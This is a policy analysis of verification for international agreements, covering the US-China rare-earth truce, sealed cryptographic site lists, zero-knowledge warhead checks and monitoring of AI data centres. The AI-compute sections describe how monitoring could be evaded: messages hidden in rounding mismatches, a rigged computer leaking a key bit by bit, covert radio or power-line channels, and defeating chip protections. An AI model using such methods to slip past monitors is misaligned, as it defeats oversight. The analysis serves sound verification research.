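The tariff war resumed in 2025. By mid-April the United States and China had each raised their new tariffs on the other above 100%, and China had begun to require licences for exports of seven rare-earth metals, some of which are key ingredients in the magnets used in electric cars and missiles. Since May 2025 the two governments have traded tariff relief for rare-earth shipments under a truce that they keep renewing.

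| Agreed | Ran or runs until | Length |
|---|---|---|
| **May 2025**, Geneva | August 2025 | 90 days |
| **August 2025** | 10 November 2025 | 90 days |
| **October 2025**, Busan | 10 November 2026 | One year |
| **September 2026**, Washington | 10 January 2027 | Two months |

The truce nearly broke down before the Busan meeting. That October, China imposed export controls on more rare earths and extended its rules to some goods that foreign companies make with Chinese materials. China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* reports that Trump threatened a further 100% tariff in response. At Busan, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States cut one of its tariffs and kept another suspended.

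China put the latest extension of its trade truce with the United States into effect in November 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026), China kept a 24% tariff on American goods suspended and a 10% tariff in force, and extended its waivers on the October export controls. The two governments had not finished a package of tariff cuts covering $60 billion of goods.

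According to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026), US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had earlier agreed on two six-month extensions but settled for two months because of concerns about compliance. He said a longer extension would depend largely on the volume and pace of rare-earth shipments. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods, much as it had under Phase One. This time the United States could respond within weeks by refusing to renew the truce.

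Short renewals keep the stakes of each exchange small, as Schelling suggested, and there is no last round that both sides know in advance. But short renewals also make it unlikely that one step will prepare the next in the way Staiger describes. A company won't close a factory or retrain its workers because of a tariff cut that may lapse in January. It has more reason to look for other suppliers, and as companies find them, a country loses less by leaving the truce. Disputes outside the truce can also end it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the strains on the truce after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November.

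### What firms reveal to get a licence

The truce never suspended the export licence requirement that China introduced in April 2025. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters of the seven original elements still need case-by-case approval. Foreign buyers have to explain what they do with the metals before exporters can get that approval.

Punjab Kesari's *Global concerns rise as China seeks sensitive business data*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation from June 2025, reports that the Chinese commerce ministry's guidelines allow officials to ask applicants for pictures of products and facilities and details of past business relationships. One company sent photographs and a video of its production line, the names of its customers, and some of their orders with the names blurred. In *Navigating China's Rare Earth Export Controls*,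 the supply-chain consultant Cameron Johnson says officials have also asked some applicants for chemical compositions and processing methods, which could help a competitor copy the product.

The files also show which companies could not manage without Chinese supplies. Bloomberg's *German Firms Hand Over Secrets That China Could Use for Leverage* (2025) reports that China could use the information to shut down German production lines, and that the German government had no comparable information about its own companies. For example, 100 foreign firms might buy a metal, and five of them might have to stop work within a month without it. A government that cannot identify those five has to cut off all 100 to be sure of hitting them, and it loses all those sales. If it has the firms' applications, it can delay just the five licences and blame the paperwork.

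These reports are good evidence that companies disclosed their supply chains and their dependence, but they do not show that China has used the information against anyone. Any government that wants to keep a material out of foreign weapons has to ask who will use it, and the United States asks similar questions before it licenses exports of advanced chips. China Services Info's *Ministry rare earth export applications approved* quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, as saying that the controls do not target any particular economy and that China approves civilian applications promptly. However, even if officials collected the information for a good reason, it would be just as useful to later officials who wanted to misuse it.

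The AI industry could have faced these questions too. CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* says the October 2025 rules provided for case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. While those rules stay suspended, chipmakers do not have to answer questions under them. If the suspension ends and chipmakers apply for licences, a later truce could suspend the rules again, but China would still have their answers.

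If the truce lapses, each government can restore its tariffs and recover much of what it had conceded, but the companies cannot take back the customer lists they disclosed. They can only make the lists less useful by building up stocks or finding other suppliers, which may take years. A and B could similarly agree to a cap on training for short, renewable periods, but if they exchanged site lists in a two-month trial, each would still have the other's list after the trial ended.

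## Committing to a declaration before revealing it

A and B could run a two-month trial more safely if they exchanged sealed lists. On the first day, each would give the other its full list in a form the other could not yet read, which cryptographers call a commitment. Each would then open single entries later, as long as the agreement held. If the agreement collapsed, the unopened entries would stay secret.

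A commitment relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the text, or to find two texts with the same hash. To commit to one data centre, B writes down its location and number of chips, adds a long random number, and sends A the hash of the whole text. Later B sends the text itself. A hashes it and checks that the result matches the earlier hash, which shows that B has not changed the text since committing to it.

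B adds the random number because A could otherwise guess the entry. If a data centre could be in any of 150,000 places and have any of 1,000 sizes, A could hash all 150 million combinations on an ordinary computer and look for a match.

B can hash each entry on its list separately and then combine the hashes in pairs until only one is left, a structure known as a Merkle tree. This lets B open one entry at a time, whereas hashing the whole list as one text would force B to open everything at once. Suppose B has eight data centres. Eight hashes become four, then two, then one, and B sends A only this top hash. To open site 5, B reveals the entry for site 5, the hash of site 6, the combined hash of sites 7 and 8, and the combined hash of sites 1 to 4. A can then recompute the top hash, which proves that site 5 was on the original list, but learns nothing about the other seven sites. Inspectors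 then go to site 5 and count the chips.

Suppose B has understated its chips at two of the eight sites, and A chooses at random which sites to open. The first opening has a 25% chance of exposing a false entry. Two openings expose at least one with a probability of 1 − (6/8 × 5/7), or 46%, and three with a probability of 64%. In general, if k of N entries are false, the chance that n openings miss all of them is

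(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

The table gives the chance that inspectors expose at least one false entry in a list of 100 sites, assuming they always recognise a false entry when they visit.

| Sites opened | One false entry | Five false entries | Ten false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 90% |
| 30 | 30% | 84% | 98% |
| 50 | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

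Opening entries at random exposes widespread lying while most of the map is still secret, but it can easily miss a single false entry. A would have to see half of B's sites to have an even chance of finding it.

When B hands over the top hash, A can't tell whether B's list is truthful, because a hash of nonsense looks just like a hash of a truthful list. The hash helps A because it stops B from revising its list after seeing A's, or after finding out which sites A's satellites have missed. Sealing the lists before A and B agree on how to calculate the limits can also reduce the incentive to misreport to get better terms, because neither side knows yet whether a longer list will help or hurt it.

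### An escrow for North Korea's sites

In 2018, the United States was asking North Korea for a list of sites, which Kim regarded as a list of targets. That year, Philippe, Glaser and Felten worked out how North Korea could commit to such a list without revealing it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019) covers the map of North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart. Perhaps 100 to 200 of these points have a site that North Korea would need to declare, but every point gets a sealed entry, even if nothing is there. North Korean diplomats could bring the top hash, which commits the country to all the entries, to the talks on a piece of paper.

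Each entry has two layers. Opening the outer layer reveals the type of facility, its coordinates and its status. The inner layer contains the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could keep this layer sealed until just before an inspection. The entry also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. North Korea would freeze production and promise not to move weapons between sites, so that the sealed inventories stayed accurate. Satellites could watch for movements.

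The entries for empty points help with sites that North Korea might leave out. If the United States suspected a site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would prove whether it had declared a site there. If it had, both sides would wait for a later inspection. If it had not, inspectors would visit to check that nothing forbidden was going on there. To hide a site, North Korea would therefore have to commit to a false statement that the place was empty, not just omit it.

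The order of the openings affects how much they prove. Philippe and colleagues note that the United States would gain more confidence by picking sites at random, but that North Korea might prefer to choose them itself, starting with sites that are already known or less sensitive. A state that chose the order could open 95 true entries in a list of 100 before reaching any of the five false ones. The two sides could agree to begin with known sites, where disclosure reveals little, and switch to random choice before the United States gave up anything important in return.

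A weak hash function could undermine the scheme. Researchers have produced two different documents with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1. A state that could do this with whole lists could prepare a true list and a false one, then decide later which to reveal. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining two functions, one chosen by each side, so that the commitment is secure if either function is sound. Unrevealed entries must stay secret for as long as the sites matter, which could be decades for a large bunker.

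The escrow's inventors have not tried it on a real arsenal. It grew out of Glaser and Philippe's *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), which looked for ways to get reluctant states to declare their warheads early. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a "Warhead Passport" that would let a state track individual warheads and prove it was keeping to treaty limits without revealing the data. A state could use a sealed declaration even without a treaty partner. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a state that had limited its deployed missiles could use public random numbers to select silos and let satellites observe that they were empty.

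### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

After North Korea opened an entry, inspectors would still have to confirm that the objects at the site were warheads, and no nuclear state wants foreigners to learn how its warheads work. One option is a machine that measures everything but shows only a green or red light. The inspectors might worry that the host had rigged the machine, and the host might worry that the machine was storing data for the inspectors.

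A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot tell what that number was.

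*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, applies this to warheads. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and leaves bubbles in a set of detectors. Before the inspection, the host secretly gives each detector enough bubbles that a genuine warhead will bring its total to an agreed number. Detectors behind parts of the warhead that block more neutrons start with more bubbles. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends with the same total, apart from random noise, as if nothing had stood in the beam. A fake makes some totals too high or too low.

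A dishonest host could prepare detectors to match a fake warhead. So the inspector waits until the host has prepared everything, then decides at random which detectors to use on the suspect object and which on a reference warhead. A host with one fake and one matching set of detectors has a 50% chance of passing each round and a 3% chance of passing five.

The 2014 results were computer calculations. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel. An arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat result, as expected. Of four altered arrangements, three stood out clearly. The other, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was less obvious, since random noise would produce a result that unusual about 1.3% of the time. The experiment used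 one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

The method proves only that two objects match. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), specialists at two American weapons laboratories, point out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that someone must first establish that the reference is a real warhead. Otherwise all the objects could be identical empty containers. Taking the reference from a deployed missile would help, but the host might have put a fake there in advance. Princeton University (2016) listed this among the unsolved problems when it announced the experiment.

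The secrecy also depends on the equipment working, so a fault could expose an honest host's secrets. If a warhead and its detectors do not match, the result reveals part of what the host had put in the detectors, and if the beam never came on, the result would reveal all of it. Marleau and colleagues add that a misalignment too small to notice in one test could give away the design over many tests. In a later experiment, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the host puts a secret filter in the beam along with the weapon, so inspectors can work out only upper limits on the weapon's contents.

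### Sealed logs for AI computing

A data centre's most valuable secrets are its models and data, and AI verification researchers want to protect them with similar methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that a state's declared computing is what the state claims, and checking that the state does no other large-scale computing in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six ways to collect evidence: security features inside AI chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

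The most detailed plan for known data centres is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. It separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. Capture must run continuously and at full speed, so its equipment should be as simple as possible. Evaluation is complicated, but it can be done later and needs only a small sample of the evidence.

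Suppose A is checking B. A's network taps copy all traffic between a group of B's AI servers and the outside world, and hash it. A receives only the hashes, and B keeps the data. B does not trust A's taps, so a glass splitter on their outgoing cable gives B a copy of whatever they send. B can then recompute the hashes from its own records and check that the taps send nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) sets out a design for such a tap.

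Weeks or months later, A picks some of the hashes at random. B must feed the matching data into an isolated room inside its own data centre. The room holds at least three sets of computers, including one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one from a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the AI computation and compares the result with B's records. It can then screen the work for forbidden uses. Nothing leaves the room unless all three agree, and if they find no problem, they release only the hashes they checked.

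Re-running the work exactly is hard because AI chips round their numbers, and the rounding depends on details such as how many requests a chip was handling at once. B has to log these details so that the re-run can match exactly. If small mismatches were normal, B could hide messages in them.

Sampling works much better on these logs than on a list of sites. If a share p of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, however many records there are. If 3,000 checks find nothing wrong, A can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the records are false. In a log of three billion records, B would have revealed only one record in a million, whereas opening 20 entries from a list of 100 sites reveals a fifth of the sites.

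In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 0.1% of the work is the work of 200 chips, too little to matter much under a cap on large training runs. A ban on particular uses is harder to check this way. Cankaya assumes that such a fleet might answer 17 billion requests a day. If 50 of those requests were for help with a forbidden weapon and A checked 11,000 requests, the chance of finding even one of the 50 would be about 1 in 30,000.

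Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated room. B would prove that a certain model had produced a certain output, without showing A the model. Cankaya cites a system that needs 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, A could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much computation, so the same assurance would require 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet. But these proofs work with whole numbers, and reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof is still an open problem.

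### Readiness, cost and leaks

No set of technical tools was ready for a treaty at the end of 2026. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme combines special-purpose hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get around both the chip features and the external devices until research had advanced much further. They thought whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner.

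Engineers have since begun pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips that uses network taps and re-running. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on racks of H100s. A government-funded team is trying to defeat those methods and is publishing both failures and successes. Both companies have an interest in the success of the technology they develop. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

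The alternatives to taps also have problems. Some AI chips can certify what they have run, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this does not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and large training runs use thousands. A rival government would also have to trust the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues estimate that if the security features proved flawed, replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

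Power meters are easier to install but much less precise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much work B could hide if A saw only how much electricity B's chips used. In the worst case, A could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the readings set no useful limit. When A could also re-run the declared work, and B was under the tightest restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, that is still the work of 11,800 chips.

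Nobody has measured what a complete system would cost. Cankaya's target is less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The number of devices depends on where they are placed. Baker and colleagues estimate that very precise checks could need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Cankaya's taps surround groups of a few hundred chips, so a fleet of 200,000 chips would need taps around several hundred groups. Those taps are enough when the chips are answering users' requests. A large training run connects far more chips, so A would need either a much larger perimeter or taps on the fast links between the chips, and engineers are still testing whether taps on those links would work.

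Even a system that releases only verdicts can leak information. A malicious computer in the isolated room could fail on purpose, and A would learn one bit from whether it failed. At one test a day, the computer could leak a 256-bit encryption key in less than nine months. If A had already stolen an encrypted copy of B's model, the key could be enough to decrypt it. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

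B could also try to get data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it more realistic to keep such channels below a few thousand bits a second than to close them. That cap would greatly limit what B could get out of a hidden workload, but would be far too high for the isolated room, where even a few leaked bits could matter.

### Hidden sites, visible sites and small answers

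A seal binds B to what it wrote, but does not help A find a data centre that B left out. A could open every entry on the list and find them all true. Opening the entries for places listed as empty would not help much either. If North Korea had hidden ten sites among its roughly 151,000 supposedly empty grid points, searching 1,000 of those points at random would have only a 6% chance of finding one. Inspectors need a lead from satellites, intelligence or a whistleblower. For AI, Koopmanschap and Barten say that an agreement with a threshold for computing power has to cover all computing power above it, including what states do not declare. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, so that large numbers cannot be diverted to a secret building.

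A seal also cannot hide what A can already see. If A has photographed B's largest data centres, sealing their entries protects only details such as the number of chips. Commitments are most useful for small or unremarkable sites, which are also the easiest to leave off the list.

A also can't check a limit at a site whose entry is still sealed. B could promise to shut down half of its chips everywhere, but A could confirm this only at the sites whose entries B had opened. Sealed lists therefore work best when small disclosures alternate with small limits, though each disclosure still adds to the other side's exit value.

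Answers that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose B proves that its data centres hold 5 million chips in total, and later that all of them except one hold 4.9 million. Each proof reveals only its own result, but together they show that the remaining site has 100,000 chips. If A could ask whether any listed site lay in a given half of a country with 151,200 grid points, and then keep halving the area, 18 answers would be enough to locate one. A and B would need to agree in advance on every question that either may ask, and work out what all the answers would reveal together.

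## Detecting a breach in time to answer it

A can use site lists and network taps to detect a breach by B, but it must do so early enough to respond. The response window is the time from the start of a secret breach until a response would be too late. Suppose B needs eight months of secret training to pull decisively ahead. If A's inspectors were certain to find the training, but only after nine months, B would have nothing to fear from them. B would worry far more about inspectors with an even chance of finding it in the first month.

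A has to do more in that time than find the evidence. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of START verification that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether the cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready.

### Breakout time and the return of sanctions

Negotiators designed the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to leave time to respond if Iran broke them. They measured that time as breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that breakout time was two to three months before the deal, and they wanted it to be at least a year for the deal's first decade.

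The deal also set deadlines for the response. If Iran refused to let inspectors into a suspicious site, the dispute could last at most 24 days. Talks over a serious violation could then take 35 days before a party took the complaint to the Security Council. After 30 more days, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This rule prevented Russia or China from vetoing the return of the old sanctions, as either could have done with new ones. The three stages add up to 89 days, which left about nine months of the year for sanctions or force to work.

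The governments did not act nearly that fast. Sanctions would return automatically once a government asked for them, but no government was required to ask. The United States left the deal in 2018, and when it tried to bring the sanctions back in 2020, most of the Council held that it had given up the right. By 2023 American officials had put the breakout time at about 12 days. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure only in August 2025, six years after Iran began to exceed the limits and two months after the attacks on its nuclear sites.

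### How much monitoring is enough

Gan models the same problem for a pause in AI development by two countries. Country A is six months ahead when both stop improving their systems, and either may secretly resume. Each country's payoff depends on what both do.

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 2.5 each |
| **One advances in secret and the other does not answer** | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the one that waits |
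| **Both race** | 1.0 each |

To get these numbers, Gan multiplies the value of a country's position if it survives by its chance of avoiding a catastrophe, then subtracts its costs. Survival is worth 1, and full control of the technology is worth another 4. Two countries that pause share control and face a 10% risk and a cost of 0.2, so each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. In a race, the risk is 40% and the cost is 0.8, so each gets 1.0. A country that breaks out alone gets full control at a 20% risk, which is worth 3.2 after costs.

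If A discovers a breach in time, it restarts its own programme, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. B's secret advance therefore gives B 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1.0 if A detects it in time. If the chance of detection is q, the advance has an expected value of 3.2 − 2.2q, which equals the 2.5 from keeping the pause when q is 32%. This low chance is enough to deter B because B would gain only 0.7 by succeeding but lose 1.5 if caught.

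A 32% chance of detecting a breach in time to answer it removes B's reason to cheat. But if B cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued control more than A had assumed, the breach would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

The chance of detection depends on the length of the window as well as the intensity of the monitoring. If monitoring a secret programme would produce an average of m findings a month, the chance of at least one finding in w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For a 12-month window, a 32% chance requires m to be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

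The two countries also have to be willing to pay for the monitoring. In the example it costs each of them 27 times m. Each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The agreement can hold only if some level of monitoring is both sufficient and affordable:

ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≤ m ≤ 1.5/27

This requires a window of at least 6.89 months.

### A window that gets shorter

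The window is 12 months when the pause begins, because a follower that has been learning from the leader slows down as it catches up. But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. The later a secret programme starts, the more chips it has, so it catches up faster even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

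| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, enough monitoring to deter a breach would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it gets from a race. The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement no longer holds. A treaty that required inspectors to find any breach within a year would be adequate on the first day but not a year later. If B started cheating in month 12, it could overtake A after 8.61 months, so inspectors who found the breach after ten months would be too late even though they had met the treaty's standard.

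If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8. It is still affordable then, but the model no longer applies, because A will restart on schedule at the end of the 36-month pause, before B could overtake it. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start.

Hesitation also moves the last date earlier, from month 18.9 to 14.8 if A needs one month to restart its programme, and to 10.9 if it needs two. This is a strong reason to settle the response in advance, as the Iran deal tried to do.

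More evenly matched rivals have less time to respond to a breach. If B had as many chips as A but was still six months behind, then at the start of the pause it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between them could not begin at the original monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost. If the two were equal in capability, any secret advance would put the cheat ahead at once, so the agreement could start only if a small lead was not decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation between equals lasts until month 12.4. A therefore has another reason to delay disclosing its training methods, because if B used them to catch up, A would have less time to respond to a breach.

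The countries can also extend the agreement by making the pause more valuable. Gan's simulations suggest that the risk of catastrophe under cooperation falls by about a third if B commits to doing as much safety research as A during the pause and A can verify it. In the example, this reduction lets the agreement last until month 25.5.

### What the example leaves out

The payoffs are illustrative, and changing them can undo the result. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the paper's simulations, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A would then rather let B go ahead than join the race, so the prospect of detection doesn't deter B. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make A's threat to join it believable, and the agreement holds from then until month 10.4.

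The model also covers only one review period. It leaves out repeated renewals, which could give both sides more to lose from a breach, and false alarms, which could make cooperation harder. It also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss. In the simulation, A would still reach the final stage of AI development first after restarting on schedule, so B gains from its breach only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

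For A and B, the model's most important omission is the damage that monitoring does by exposing secrets. The cost of 27 covers resources such as staff and equipment, and Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. A rough way to include the harm from exposure is to add it to the cost of monitoring. At the start of the pause, the agreement holds as long as the total is no more than 47 times m. If exposure harmed each country by even three-quarters of the resource cost, the total would exceed that limit.

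Exposure also raises exit value, which spending on equipment does not. Suppose B's knowledge of A's sites raises B's payoff from an unanswered breach from 3.2 to 3.5, while its payoff from a race stays at 1.0 because A has learned just as much about B. The chance of detection needed to deter B then rises from 32% to 40%, and the shortest workable window rises from 6.89 months to 9.2. The agreement would last until about month 10 instead of month 18.9. More monitoring, the usual remedy, would also expose each side further to the other.

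### Rules built into chips

Monitoring can catch B only after it has started a breach, whereas hardware could prevent a chip from doing forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss AI chips of this kind in *Part III* of a series on what they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each chip carries a second processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, that can report what the chip has done or enforce rules on what it may do. States could therefore build an agreement on verification alone or on a shared set of rules.

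With verification alone, B can begin training on the day it decides to cheat. If the chips enforce a cap, B first has to defeat the protection on thousands of them. Suppose this takes two months, and inspectors are as likely to notice the tampering as the training. The window is then two months longer throughout the pause, and in Gan's example the agreement would last to about month 28. The cap also takes effect without anyone in A's government having to decide. B might also reveal less, because A needs proof that the cap is in force but may not need a record of what each chip computed.

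All this depends on both sides trusting the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough testing of perhaps one finished device in every thousand. If someone had compromised a batch of 1,000, this testing would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. That helps against a cheat who needs many chips for a large training run. A thief copying a powerful model out of a protected data centre might need to compromise only one device, and the test would almost certainly miss it. States would also have to keep track of chips without the second processor, since a large enough stockpile of them would fall outside the rules.

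A could also use the protection against B. If the chips needed a licence to keep operating and A had planted a flaw in the licensing mechanism, A might be able to restrict B's chips. That would raise A's exit value, because A could restrict them as it left the agreement. Aarne and Petrie consider giving each device two security processors, one made by each side, and locking the device if the two give different results. Neither side could then secretly permit a violation, but either could presumably shut the device down by making its own processor give a different result.

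### Data centres as collateral

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a long slowdown, deliberately gives each country this power over the other. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where each could easily seize the other's. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, told Lawfare in August 2026 that if the deal collapsed, each country would move to take the data centres within its reach, and the owners would destroy their chips to stop the other side from getting them. Both countries would be left with the data centres they had when the deal began. The new sites would also have kill switches that either country could use, but building the sites abroad would work even if someone had sabotaged the switches.

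The arrangement lowers exit value because a country that leaves loses most of the computing power it could use to exploit what it has learned. Kokotajlo regards it as a fail-safe that Plan A could do without, but at greater risk. Kokotajlo fears that without it, a collapse might lead the two countries to fire missiles at data centres on each other's soil and start a world war.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes a critic who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily attack it. Mowshowitz does not think getting Canada to agree would be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked out.

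### Chips that accumulate during a pause

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, raises a more basic objection in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Davidson argues that the plan holds back software while the world builds the hardware for a much faster race. On the plan's own projections, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson cites an AI Futures Project estimate that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

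These speeds are guesses. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times the computing power might make progress only three times faster, which would still shorten a year to about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps have to follow one another. Ten week-long experiments that must run in sequence take ten weeks, however many chips are available. This makes the figure of less than a day hard to believe, but even a window of a few weeks would be alarming, because the governments that invoked the return of UN sanctions on Iran took years to act.

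For the collateral to work, the injured country would have to detect the breach within days, destroy the other's data centres before troops could arrive to defend them, and be willing to do it. Forethought's article treats willingness as the greatest worry. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each side from striking. Here the same fear would stop China from destroying American data centres after an American breach, since the United States would then destroy China's. China would also lose more, with its computing power falling from about half of the American total to a tenth, because most of the older chips the two countries keep in reserve are American. The two countries would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well, or the cheat could quickly rebuild.

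Kokotajlo accepts that the extra computing power would make a collapse more dangerous, and proposes the kill switches and the exchange of locations to address this. Seizing a data centre is more tempting than destroying one, since the attacker might get to keep the chips, and this partly answers the doubt about whether a party would be willing to act. But seizing B's data centres would still give B a reason to seize A's. In Gan's terms, the collateral deters B only if A would be better off acting than waiting, and under the plan A would lose a great deal by acting.

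Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems might destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a breach. That would remove the hesitation, but it would make false alarms far more dangerous, because destroying a data centre, unlike restoring sanctions, cannot be undone. If the detection system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one during a three-year pause would be about 30%.

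Davidson prefers the alternative of limiting hardware first and letting capabilities grow slowly through better software. If this went badly, the two countries could still add chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to scrap valuable data centres once built. However, better software is likely to leak to secret projects, and AI that improves mainly through more computing power may be easier to make safe, because its developers can keep to designs whose reasoning people can read. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall, but reversibility is a strong argument for limiting hardware first when nobody yet knows whether the collateral would work. Limiting hardware would also address the problem in Gan's model, because the response window would stop shrinking if both countries stopped adding chips when the pause began.

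### Smaller steps and lost time

Dividing an agreement into smaller steps lowers the exit value at each step, but the agreement takes longer to complete. In the earlier example of alternating disclosures and limits, three rounds were enough when complete knowledge of the rival was worth 15, but six were needed when it was worth 18. Suppose a pause in training is in force throughout and each round takes four months. Three rounds would end in month 12, when Gan's agreement still holds. Six would end in month 24, five months after it has failed. To finish six rounds by month 18.9, the parties would have to complete each one, including the inspections, in about three months. The two examples measure payoffs differently, so these dates only illustrate how the conflict arises.

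A and B could ease the conflict by capping the number of chips in the first round, so that they lose less response time in later rounds. Before the pause begins, they could also exchange sealed lists, test inspection equipment at sites both already know about, and agree on the response to a breach, since these steps would reveal little to a rival still free to race. The more sensitive disclosures, which A and B would most want to divide into small steps, would have to wait until the limits were in force.

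## Orders proposed for agreements on advanced AI

By early December 2026 the United States and China had taken none of these preparatory steps, but they had started to talk. On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up the alert channel and a dialogue, which both governments described as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

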